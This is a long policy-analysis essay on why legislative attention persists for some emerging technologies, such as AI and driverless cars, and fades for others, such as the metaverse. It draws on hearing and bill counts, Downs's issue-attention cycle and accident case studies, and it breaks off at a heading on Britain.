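# Which emerging technologies keep legislators' attention and which fade with the hype

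## Five technologies and how legislative attention is measured

Legislatures have limited time for hearings and debate, and new technologies compete for it with taxes, health care and war. Over the past quarter century, nanotechnology, driverless cars, cryptocurrency, the metaverse and frontier AI each gained legislators' attention at a time when enthusiasts were calling them transformative. The US Congress has since treated them very differently. It passed a nanotechnology research act in 2003 and has continued to fund the programme. The House passed a driverless-car bill in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. Crypto companies got a federal law on dollar-backed tokens in 2025. The metaverse has almost disappeared from Congress's agenda. AI takes up far more committee time than it did before 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 Congress had passed no broad law to regulate it.

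The puzzle is why excitement that looked so similar at the start led to such different outcomes. Any answer depends on how attention is defined, and the available counts are less reliable than they seem.

### What the five are, and when they peaked

Nanotechnology is engineering at a scale of roughly one to a hundred nanometres, where materials can behave in unusual ways. It received the most publicity in the first half of the 2000s. Driverless cars steer, brake and navigate without a human driver. Publicity about them peaked between about 2016 and 2018, when carmakers were promising fleets within a few years and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

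Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that a network of computers records on a shared ledger, with no central bank behind them. Interest peaked in late 2021, a year before the exchange FTX collapsed, although a second price boom in 2025 makes that date arguable. The metaverse was the idea of shared, persistent three-dimensional worlds that people would enter through headsets or screens. Interest in it had a short, clear peak in the months after Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021.

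Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Publicity jumped when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and may not have peaked yet. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic, with a warning of existential risk, went viral that month, and that a debate over slowing AI development dominated American technology policy.

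These dates matter because lasting attention means substantial legislative activity on a subject three or more years after publicity about it peaked. This test is easy to apply to nanotechnology. For AI, it can be applied in 2026 if publicity peaked in 2023, but not until 2029 if the peak was in September 2026. There is no agreed way to identify the peak. Hype, meaning publicity and investment that run ahead of what a technology can do at the time, is hard to measure, and Chowdhury and Marler argue that current methods are not good enough to base policy on. Deciding what counts as "substantial" also takes judgement. A standing programme with its own budget would qualify, but one stray bill a year would not.

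### What researchers count

Legislative attention is the bills, hearings, debate, committee time, staff and budget lines that a legislature devotes to a subject, whether or not a law results. The usual measures of it differ mainly in how much legislators have to put into producing them.

Mentions take legislators the least effort, since even a passing reference to "artificial intelligence" adds one to the total. AI Index (2021), an edition of the yearly statistical survey of AI hosted by Stanford University, found that mentions of AI in the Congressional Record more than tripled from the 115th Congress (2017–18) to the 116th (2019–20), well before ChatGPT. Mentions in legislative proceedings worldwide rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according to figures from a later edition reproduced in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025).

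Bills take a little more effort, but not much. Any member can introduce one, and members had introduced more than 15,000 in the current Congress by June 2026, according to the tracking service Legis1. An earlier Legis1 bulletin, *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*, counted 145 AI bills in the same Congress as of about February 2026, of which one had passed. AI bills are therefore roughly one in a hundred, though the two figures are some months apart. Bill counts also include a good deal of repetition. ACLU and CNTR (2026), a joint study by the American Civil Liberties Union and a technology centre at Brown University, used computational methods to compare 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, and describes proposals that often borrow and refine one another's language.

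Holding a hearing takes more commitment than introducing a bill, since a committee chair has to use one of a limited number of days for it. *Policy Attention in State and Nation* (Lowery, Gray and Baumgartner 2008) calls the number of hearings a now standard measure of attention in Washington. For the states, where comparable hearing data are hard to find, it counts bills instead.

The best current series on AI is in *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It counts the people who testified at AI-related congressional hearings: 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The chapter's online summary shows a dip in 2024, which may not mean that interest waned. Lowery and his co-authors noticed that Congress seems to hold fewer hearings in election years, which include 2024 and 2026.

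Committee and floor votes take still more effort, and laws take the most. Budget lines also measure attention, although few people outside the appropriations committees read them. A funding package that Congress took up in January 2026 would guarantee at least $55 million for AI measurement work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and allow up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). These sums are small, but they would pay for staff who will keep working on the subject after media coverage fades.

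### Where the counts disagree

Stanford HAI sorts its AI witness figures by subject. Between 2017 and 2025, it counted 60 House witnesses on general AI governance, 49 on national security, and 6 on "transportation and autonomous systems", the category closest to driverless cars. The House passed a driverless-car bill in that period, so the low count probably reflects the method more than a lack of interest. The series covers hearings about AI, and a hearing on vehicle safety standards may not be classified as one, even when it concerns self-driving vehicles. Because the count depends so much on how hearings are categorized, it is a poor guide to attention to driverless cars.

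Counts of AI bills conflict in a similar way. The AI Index found 88 federal AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. Legis1 counted 145 over about thirteen months, which at an annual rate would be a drop of more than a quarter since 2023. Nothing else in the record points to such a drop, and Legis1 does not state its method, so the safer conclusion is that the two sources used different definitions of "AI bill."

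For example, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) reports 131 new state AI laws for 2024, while MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, reports nearly 100 in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Neither number is wrong, because the count depends on whether it includes laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence" but aren't about it.

Whether the House voted on AI in one week of September 2026 depends on whether bills about data centres, where AI runs, count as AI legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. According to the Associated Press, the House had passed a bill the day before on whether data centres should bear the full cost of the new power they need. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) described that bill as the one AI action Congress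 could plausibly finish before the November elections. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, excludes chips and data centres from its scope, so a researcher who follows it would leave the bill out.

Different measures can also disagree because attention moves between governments. Lowery and colleagues compared twelve policy areas in the late 1990s and found that insurance drew very few hearings in Congress but ranked second in bills introduced in the states. Their account of immigration shows how this can happen. After Congress failed to act in 2007, state legislators introduced 1,562 immigration bills that year and enacted 240. A measure of congressional activity alone would have shown attention declining. The influence seems to run mostly from Congress to the states. Earlier work by the same three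 political scientists found that more congressional hearings on a topic led to more state bills on it in the same year and the next, whereas their 2008 paper found little sign that aggregate state activity influenced Congress.

### When the name changes

Keyword counts become unreliable when people stop using the keyword. Enthusiasm for "the metaverse" soured quickly, and the European Commission used the term "virtual worlds" in its 2023 strategy on the subject. Researchers now use "advanced materials" to describe much of the work for which they would once have sought funding as "nanotechnology". In both cases, a keyword search for the older term shows a collapse in attention, but part of the drop comes from the change in wording.

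The distortion goes the other way for AI. The Congressional Research Service describes AI as an umbrella term for many technologies, including facial recognition, and the definition Congress wrote into law in 2020 covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. Plenty of software that wasn't called AI in 2015 fits that definition. As the term became fashionable, people began applying it to older debates about automated hiring and surveillance, which probably explains some of the growth in "AI bills". The National Conference of State Legislatures, cited by the Research Service, found more than 1,000 state bills containing the term by late April 2025, including commemorative resolutions. Counts can also miss relevant laws. Stanford HAI's state tracker counts a law only if its final text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence",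 so it omits a statute on "automated decision systems" that avoids the phrase.

The practical remedy is to track the work a term refers to, even when its name changes. Attention has lasted if the same office carries on under a new title with the same budget line and largely the same staff, but not if the term survives only in speeches. This method is slower than a keyword search and requires more judgement, which is presumably why so few published counts use it.

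### Attention and enactment

None of this measures whether a legislature acts, so a subject can count as holding its attention for a decade even if few bills become law. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The pattern is the same in the states. *More than 1000 AI Bills Later*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that New York legislators introduced 30 bills in 2025 on how public agencies use AI, and that few became law.

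The reverse also happens and is harder to notice. Once Congress has created a programme, annual spending bills can renew it without anyone making a speech about it, and agencies go on issuing rules and guidance under old statutes. The subject then looks inactive by any count of hearings or mentions, even though the government is still spending money on it and companies are still complying with the rules.

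Legislators may also keep debating a technology after they pass a law on it. Colorado enacted a broad AI law in May 2024. In 2025 its legislators tried to narrow the law, failed to agree, and delayed the main compliance dates to mid-2026. Counting only the 2024 enactment would miss this later attention.

### How a bill moves through Congress

Most outcomes in the five cases depended on a particular step in the federal process. A member introduces a bill, and the chamber's leadership refers it to a committee. Most bills die there because the chair never takes them up. If the chair does, the committee usually holds a hearing, amends the text, and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. A bill that passes this vote has "cleared committee." In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what reaches the floor, so a bill can clear committee with support from both parties and still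 wait indefinitely for a floor vote.

In the Senate, a bill also normally needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, which is called cloture, and one party seldom holds that many seats. Senators can skip the procedure only if none of them objects. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Bills still unfinished at the end of a two-year Congress die, and if a sponsor reintroduces one, it counts as a new bill.

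Must-pass bills let members get round much of this. Congress renews some legislation on a schedule, above all the annual defense bill and the spending bills, and members attach other measures to it that would never get floor time alone. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the Congressional Research Service calls arguably the most expansive federal AI law, passed as one division of a defense act. Nearly half of the AI laws the Service counted were provisions in defense or spending legislation. Many attached measures start out as separate bills, so a bill count can list one as never passed even though its text became law inside another act.

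Preemption is a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject. Lowery and colleagues give a standard example, the 1974 federal act on employee benefits, which overrides most state laws relating to employers' health plans. Preemption has become the main goal in AI policy. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that revived the idea for a shorter period. Preemption gives companies a reason to keep Congress interested, because only Congress can relieve them of fifty different sets of rules.

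### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why legislative attention lasts for some technologies and not for others. The publicity view is that attention rises and falls with media and public interest. The events view is that it follows real-world use and the accidents or losses that use brings. The organised-interest view is that it lasts when a well-funded group wants something from the legislature. The institutions view is that it lasts when agencies, budgets and recurring duties keep a subject on the agenda, even without public interest.

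The choice of measure can favour one explanation over another. Mentions and new bills respond fastest to headlines, so a study that counts only those will tend to favour the publicity view. Budget lines change slowly and last after news coverage fades, so measuring them favours the institutions view. Lobbying often targets a single clause in a must-pass bill, which neither measure would detect.

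## The view that attention follows publicity: the metaverse

In his classic paper *Up and down with ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1972) asked why Americans had suddenly begun to worry about pollution and how long the worry would last. He argued that attention to most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" of rising interest and then boredom, which reflects the behaviour of the public and the media more than changes in real conditions. The publicity view applies the same idea to legislatures.

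### Downs's cycle and Gartner's

Downs divided the cycle into five stages. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic event such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967 makes the public aware of the problem, and politicians promise to solve it soon. In the third, people slowly realise that a solution would take a lot of money and also sacrifices from those who benefit from the arrangements behind the problem, as car owners do from the traffic that causes smog. In the fourth, interest declines because some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, and usually because a newer issue is entering the second stage. In the post-problem stage, the issue is in "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional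 revivals.

Not every problem goes through this cycle. Those that do tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population, and to come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not exciting to watch, or no longer are. The riots held the public's attention while television showed them every night, and interest in their causes dropped sharply once the coverage stopped.

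Downs based his account on his own reading of events. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the pattern in the structure of the US government. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and found that almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. They then compared the peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. Social welfare was the only area where organisational activity peaked before public concern.

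That is respectable support for the publicity view, but a decade is a coarse unit, and the evidence concerns agencies rather than legislatures. One of the seven matches also depends partly on Peters and Hogwood's inference that defense came top in the 1940s, because during the Second World War Gallup often asked for the most important problem "other than winning the war". They concede that a war does not fade from public attention in the way Downs described.

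Gartner's hype cycle looks similar, and people often confuse the two. Gartner is a consultancy that advises companies on which technologies to buy and when, and its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first version in 1995. The curve begins with an Innovation Trigger, when a possible breakthrough attracts press coverage, often before anyone has a usable product. Stories of early success push it up to the Peak of Inflated Expectations. It falls into the Trough of Disillusionment as trials disappoint and weaker suppliers fail. On the Slope of Enlightenment, the surviving suppliers improve their products and customers learn what the technology is good for. Mainstream adoption takes off on the Plateau of Productivity.

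The two cycles are alike mostly in their first halves. Downs's cycle follows the public's interest in a problem and ends with the problem largely unsolved and forgotten. Gartner's follows what businesses expect of a product and ends with most of them using it. A technology could therefore reach Gartner's plateau years after the public had stopped thinking about it. By then, legislators would have more to regulate but less public encouragement to do so.

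Gartner's evidence is also softer than the curve suggests. Its analysts look at forecasts, talk to suppliers and customers, sometimes check Google Trends, and then debate where each technology belongs. A single chart can involve dozens of them. Pollock and Williams, who study the technology business at the University of Edinburgh, point out that for much of the twentieth century people regarded hype as a nuisance or even a danger. Gartner turned it into something clients could plan around. Tests of whether technologies follow the curve have given it little support. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found mismatches. In 2024 The Economist's *Free exchange* column, also starting from Gartner's placements, estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption.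 Many others spread without these swings.

The publicity view is consistent with this, since it requires only that public interest rise and fall, not that it recover. It has more trouble explaining how the cycle starts. Downs's and Gartner's models both begin when something catches the public's attention, but neither can predict what will. *News coverage of controversial emerging technologies* (Anderson, Brossard and Scheufele, 2016) tracks print and online mentions of a 2009 medical paper on Chinese factory workers who died of lung damage after long exposure to nanoparticles. The finding seemed certain to make news because it was new, negative and controversial, and could have mattered to many people. English-language print media almost entirely ignored it. Online media covered it more, and Anderson and her co-authors suggest that online outlets may not follow the same attention cycle as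 print.

This was one event, and the study measured only news coverage, so it cannot show what legislators would have done if newspapers had picked up the story. The case still makes Downs's model harder to use for forecasting, because deaths linked to a fashionable technology did not reach the stage of alarmed discovery.

### The metaverse in Washington

Neal Stephenson coined the word "metaverse" in *Snow Crash*, and in October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook after it, promising "an embodied internet". Nvidia, Microsoft and Roblox quickly sought a share of the market. *Virtual Worlds, Real Politics* (Zhang and Wang, 2025), a comparison of metaverse policy in thirteen jurisdictions, notes that Google Trends showed public interest waning by early 2022. On the three-year test, lasting attention would therefore mean substantial legislative activity from about the start of 2025.

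Congress had barely begun to consider the metaverse when interest in it declined. Roll Call's *Tech industry seeks new frontiers as Congress lags behind*, from early 2022, describes security researchers who worried about harassment and disinformation in virtual worlds, and about headsets that could track users' eye movements to place advertisements. The XR (extended reality) Association, which represents companies including Meta, Microsoft and Google, was already talking to legislators. Its policy chief said this was an improvement on earlier technologies, when companies had approached Congress only after the damage was done. A software industry lobbyist said that data-privacy bills would cover the new technologies as well, but Congress had been debating those bills for four years and none had become law.

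Most congressional activity on the metaverse came later in 2022. In August, the Congressional Research Service published a primer on it for members. The same month, the CHIPS and Science Act, a law mainly about semiconductor factories and research funding, made "immersive technology" one of its key research areas. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, led the effort to include it. He and a bipartisan group of senators also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to study the subject.

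By September 2023 public interest had been falling for about a year and a half, and few people still followed the subject. Politico's *The Metaverse Wonks Unite* (2023) reports that Young announced at the third annual AR/VR Policy Conference in Washington that the GAO study was due in mid-2024, and called this his "drop the mic" moment. The reporter took the excitement over a forthcoming study as a sign of how early the government's work was. A State Department official told the same audience that the United States needed a vision for the technology, like those China and Europe already had.

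### Europe, South Korea and China

The European Union produced more policy documents. Zhang and Wang collected 34 from 2021 to 2024: six from the EU, five from Japan, four each from China, South Korea and the United Kingdom, three from the United States, and the rest from smaller or less active jurisdictions. The European Commission published a strategy on "Web 4.0 and virtual worlds" in July 2023, and the European Parliament adopted a resolution on virtual worlds in January 2024. Neither was legally binding, and the EU mostly relied on its existing and forthcoming rules on data protection, online platforms and AI. Finland, the first member state with a national metaverse strategy, used it to warn about dependence on foreign technology companies.

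The count of six EU documents somewhat overstates the EU's attention to the metaverse, because Zhang and Wang include general measures such as the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. For the United States, they include an executive order on AI. A government can therefore have many documents in the collection without having thought much about the metaverse.

South Korea went furthest. In 2021, Seoul's city government published a plan to offer public services through a metaverse platform. The science ministry followed in 2022 with a national strategy that coined the term "K-Metaverse" and tied the technology to pop music and other cultural exports. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the National Assembly received the Virtual Convergence Industry Promotion Act as a bill on 8 December 2023 and passed it on 1 February 2024. The Asia Business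 Daily's *The World's 'First' Metaverse Industry Promotion Act Enacted... Effective August* quotes the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, calling it the first law of its kind in the world.

The act puts promotion ahead of regulation. Hyun, Kim and Park (2025), in *Evolving Legislative Models for IT Convergence*, single out two of its devices, self-regulation by the industry and "provisional standards". Companies with new products often cannot tell whether an existing law applies to them, or how far. Under a provisional standard, the government can settle that question for a virtual world with a temporary interpretation, without waiting for the Assembly to amend the law. All three researchers are professors at Sogang University's Metaverse Graduate School in Seoul, and the existence of such a school in 2025 suggests that the subject had become established in Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *The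 Metaverse Market's 'Light of Hope'* reports that the cabinet approved the detailed rules on 19 August 2024, nine days before the act took effect.

China's metaverse policy came almost entirely from ministries and local governments. Zhang and Wang cite a count of more than fifty metaverse policies from over thirty provinces and cities since 2022. In 2023 the central government added a three-year action plan for the industry that prioritized spatial computing, holographic displays and fast mobile networks and aimed to reduce reliance on foreign platforms. Very little of this counts as legislative attention, because no legislature had to spend time on it.

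Zhang and Wang's comparison is strained for the United States. They class it with China as a "techno-economic vanguard", while acknowledging that Washington never issued a metaverse strategy. They base the classification on American influence over technical standards and on chip export controls. These give the United States power over the hardware that virtual worlds need, but they are weak evidence that anyone in Congress had the metaverse in mind.

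By late 2025 enthusiasm had faded almost everywhere. Meta had turned towards AI. Dubai, which had announced plans to become one of the world's top ten metaverse economies, held a metaverse assembly in 2022 and never repeated it. China had also shifted resources towards AI, and its national action plan ended in December 2025, though Zhang and Wang expect institutional inertia to keep metaverse projects going. The EU entered 2026 with a strategy and a resolution but no dedicated act. In the United States, the main legislative result was a research category in a 2022 law. Among China, the EU, the United States and South Korea, only South Korea had a statute devoted to the metaverse.

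### Attention moves to generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen months after Facebook changed its name to Meta, and within months Congress was giving generative AI the attention that enthusiasts had expected for the metaverse. The number of AI bills and the amount of testimony at AI hearings rose sharply in 2023.

This fits well with Downs's theory that issues lose the public's attention partly because a newer one makes "a more novel and thus more powerful claim" on it. Virtual worlds had become no safer in the meantime, and Congress had resolved none of the worries about harassment, children and eye-tracking data. The metaverse also had the backing of some of the richest companies in the world, a trade association that had approached legislators early, a sympathetic senator and an annual conference. None of this kept it on the agenda once public interest had gone.

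The other views can also explain the decline. The events view predicts that Congress would lose interest, because few people were using virtual worlds and no disaster had occurred. The companies wanted research money and light regulation, and it suited them reasonably well for Congress to do nothing more, so their failure to hold its attention is only weak evidence against the organised-interest view. The institutions view can explain the decline by the fact that no agency had a continuing duty to deal with the metaverse.

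The publicity view is strongest in explaining why Congress first became interested in the metaverse. In early 2022 there were hardly any users to protect or accidents to investigate, and no agency was urging legislators to take up the subject. But Facebook had recently renamed itself Meta, and there was a great deal of press coverage. Industry lobbying helped, but publicity had created the subject the industry was lobbying about.

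The claim that AI displaced the metaverse is partly guesswork. Attention to AI would probably have surged in 2023 anyway, and Congress had given the metaverse so little time that there wasn't much to displace. The switch to terms such as "virtual worlds" also makes the collapse in attention to the metaverse look larger than it was.

### What continued after the publicity

South Korea is the hardest case for the publicity view, because its Assembly passed the metaverse act about two years after interest had begun to fall worldwide. A defender could say that legislatures are slow and that the act grew out of plans made during the boom, when the ministry published its strategy. Such delays do occur. Congress's modest activity also came mostly after the peak, and in a third of the policy areas that Peters and Hogwood examined, government reorganised a decade after public concern was highest.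 But a publicity view that allows for a delay of any length would fit nearly any outcome.

Some evidence also suggests that the fall in enthusiasm was itself a reason for the Korean law. The Asia Business Daily's *Metaverse Finds Its Name After 24 Years... Metaverse Law Companies Cheer* describes a stagnant industry that hoped the act would revive it. The founder of one company, in business since 2000, was delighted that the law had finally given the firm an identity. If legislators act because enthusiasm for an industry has fallen, their attention rises as publicity falls, which is the opposite of what we would expect if attention followed publicity.

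Zhang and Wang offer a broader explanation for why governments kept issuing metaverse policies as the market shrank. They argue that officials had invested effort and reputation and wanted to look ready for the future, and that digital ministries, consultancies and think tanks benefited from continued interest in the subject. This seems right for Korea and China, but it is an interpretation of policy texts that they do not test against other explanations. The documents also end in 2024, so they show that governments continued through the decline, but not that attention lasted, which would require activity in 2025 or later. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that some of the strategies were largely symbolic.

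The American record looks different if one follows the concerns rather than the word "metaverse". Politico found in 2023 that the most immediate issues for legislators interested in the metaverse were privacy and child safety, the same as for the ordinary internet. Both subjects had their own bills before and after the renaming. Downs allowed for this when he wrote that parts of a faded issue may attach themselves to whatever problem comes next. A count of metaverse bills therefore understates how much time Congress spent on the harms that virtual worlds might cause.

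General privacy bills probably miss some of the questions the metaverse raised, however. Panellists at the 2023 conference disagreed about whether privacy laws from the social media era would suit smart glasses that record passers-by's faces and the wearer's eye movements. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the technology cannot work without such intimate data. A general bill written for phones and websites may not settle that argument, and fewer legislators have a reason to raise it now that the metaverse is out of fashion.

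Downs himself raised the most damaging objection to a simple publicity view. He wrote that problems that have gone through the cycle almost always receive more attention afterwards than they did before anyone discovered them, because governments set up programmes and agencies during the period of enthusiasm and these outlive it. Peters and Hogwood found some support for this in the five policy areas they compared, where organisational activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. The increase was not uniform, though. Transportation had about twenty organisational changes a decade before its peak in the 1960s and 22 in the more than twelve years after it, so its rate did not rise.

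Downs's example of an institution that outlasted public attention was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the Johnson administration had set up for its War on Poverty. It was still running in 1972, although poverty had left the headlines. Congress replaced the office about three years later and abolished its successor in 1981, but some of its work continued as grants to the states. Peters and Hogwood call such replacements "succession" and found that they make up a much larger share of activity after a peak than during it.

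On this account, how much attention survives the hype depends on what a government put in place during it. By the end of the metaverse boom, the Korean government had an act to administer and the power to issue provisional standards, while the U.S. Congress had added a phrase to a list of research priorities and ordered a report.

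## The view that attention follows use and accidents: driverless cars

The metaverse had few users and no disasters, so its decline cannot show whether either would have held Congress's interest. Driverless cars have had both, so they should be the best case for the view that attention follows use and accidents. Crashes prompted officials to act, which partly supports that view, but most of those officials worked in state and federal agencies, and the best-known death made it harder for Congress to pass a bill.

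### Focusing events

Political scientists call a sudden harm that pushes a subject up the agenda a focusing event. The term comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington and described policy-making as three separate streams. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises the streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government should fix. In the policy stream, experts work out possible solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. Kingdon argued that policy changes when the three come together during a short "window of opportunity", which a disaster, among other things, can open.

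Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, made the idea testable. His 1997 book *After Disaster* compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until afterwards. He usually looks for effects in the two years after an event.

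Cars are an odd subject for the theory, as Kingdon's own example shows. A plane crash kills many people in one place, so it becomes a focusing event. Car crashes kill far more people in total, but the deaths are scattered, so they mostly don't. More than 35,000 people die on American roads each year, and few of those deaths lead to a hearing in Congress. A death caused by a driverless car is so unusual that journalists and politicians treat it more like a plane crash.

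Attention does not necessarily lead to a law. Birkland originally suggested that a disaster clarifies the causes of a problem and so narrows the debate over what to do, but his *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) calls this account incomplete at best. Events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but they need what Kingdon called an accompaniment, meaning ideas and proposals already in circulation. Many provisions of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had been on conservative wish lists for years. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. Congress legislated on what it could most easily reach, criminal penalties and money for school security.

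National television showed Alaskan wildlife covered in oil after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, and Birkland credits the outrage with ending a fourteen-year deadlock over a federal law on oil spills. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, another of his cases, was at least as famous but led to less concrete change. It did no visible damage, politicians were already polarised about nuclear power, and the industry argued to Congress that the plant's backup systems had worked.

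### Two bills and a death in Arizona

Congress was busiest with driverless cars before ordinary customers could ride in one. In July 2017 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the SELF DRIVE Act 54 to 0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 6 September. Federal safety standards assumed a human driver, and a manufacturer could get exemptions for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. The bill would have raised that limit in steps to 100,000. It would also have preempted state laws on how the vehicles were designed and built, while leaving licensing, insurance and traffic rules to the states. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version, the AV START Act, in October.

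Activity in state legislatures followed the same pattern. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted six states with bills on autonomous vehicles in 2012, 20 in 2016 and 33 in 2017. Publicity and the carmakers' wish for exemptions can explain this rise, but use and accidents cannot, since almost nobody was using the cars and they had killed no pedestrians.

AV START's sponsors hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, without a full debate, but some Democrats objected. On 14 March 2018 five of them, including Dianne Feinstein of California and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, sent the sponsors a list of safety objections. Four days later, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night.

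The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, later reconstructed the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it started predicting her path from scratch. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety operator was looking at a phone. The board blamed the operator, but also Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight.

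The death clearly met Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, and what followed fits his later account better than his earlier one. Supporters of AV START said the death showed the need for national rules, while Blumenthal said it showed that the technology had a long way to go. John Thune, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, tried and failed to attach the bill to a spending package in December 2018, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2019.

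The common claim that the Tempe crash killed the bill is probably too strong. Objections to the bill came before the crash, and trial lawyers and their allies had a separate dispute over whether companies could force injured passengers into private arbitration. The crash made it easier for the objectors to hold out and more awkward for their colleagues to press them. Without it, the sponsors might or might not have won over the holdouts by the end of the year.

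The crash didn't end congressional attention either. On 20 November 2019, the day after the safety board met to adopt its findings, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on automated vehicles, where the board's chairman testified. Within Birkland's two years, the death had led to hearings but no statute.

### The forecasts and what arrived

Companies had promised the cars would be common by then. In August 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in high-volume ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later the president of Lyft predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it expected to launch robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. Nine days after the Tempe crash, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced an order for up to 20,000 Jaguars that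 could provide a million trips a day. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

None of this happened on time. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, but in August 2023 it was still providing only about 10,000 paid rides a week.

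The growth came later, after many people had stopped expecting it. Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 150,000 in October 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026. The last figure is about 57,000 a day, less than 6 per cent of the daily trips Waymo had projected for its Jaguars alone.

The delay meant that Congress's 2017 bills addressed a problem that didn't yet exist. There were no passengers to complain if the Senate did nothing, and for several years state rules allowed the companies to test as many cars as they could build.

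### State permits and federal crash reports

Those state rules differed a good deal. California has required a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing on public roads since 2014. In December 2016, Uber started carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, and the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company and the lack of red tape. Ducey suspended Uber's testing fifteen months later, eight days after Herzberg's death.

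California's most important use of its permit power came in 2023. That August, the state's utilities commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, the robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about twenty feet. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It judged that the cars were unsafe to operate and that the company had misrepresented safety information about them. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days and never restarted its robotaxi service. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

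An accident thus shut down one of the two leading American robotaxi companies in 22 days, without a vote by legislators. The federal government also had a way to respond to accidents without new legislation, though a weaker one. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles, used investigative powers that Congress had granted long before to order manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The agency has amended the order three times, most recently in June 2025, when it relaxed some reporting terms. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its reports on the San Francisco crash had left out the dragging.

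These episodes are hard to count as legislative attention because legislatures did so little in them. They support the institutions view as much as the events view. The crash set the timing, but a regulator with the power to withdraw a permit made the decision.

### Britain legislates without a crash

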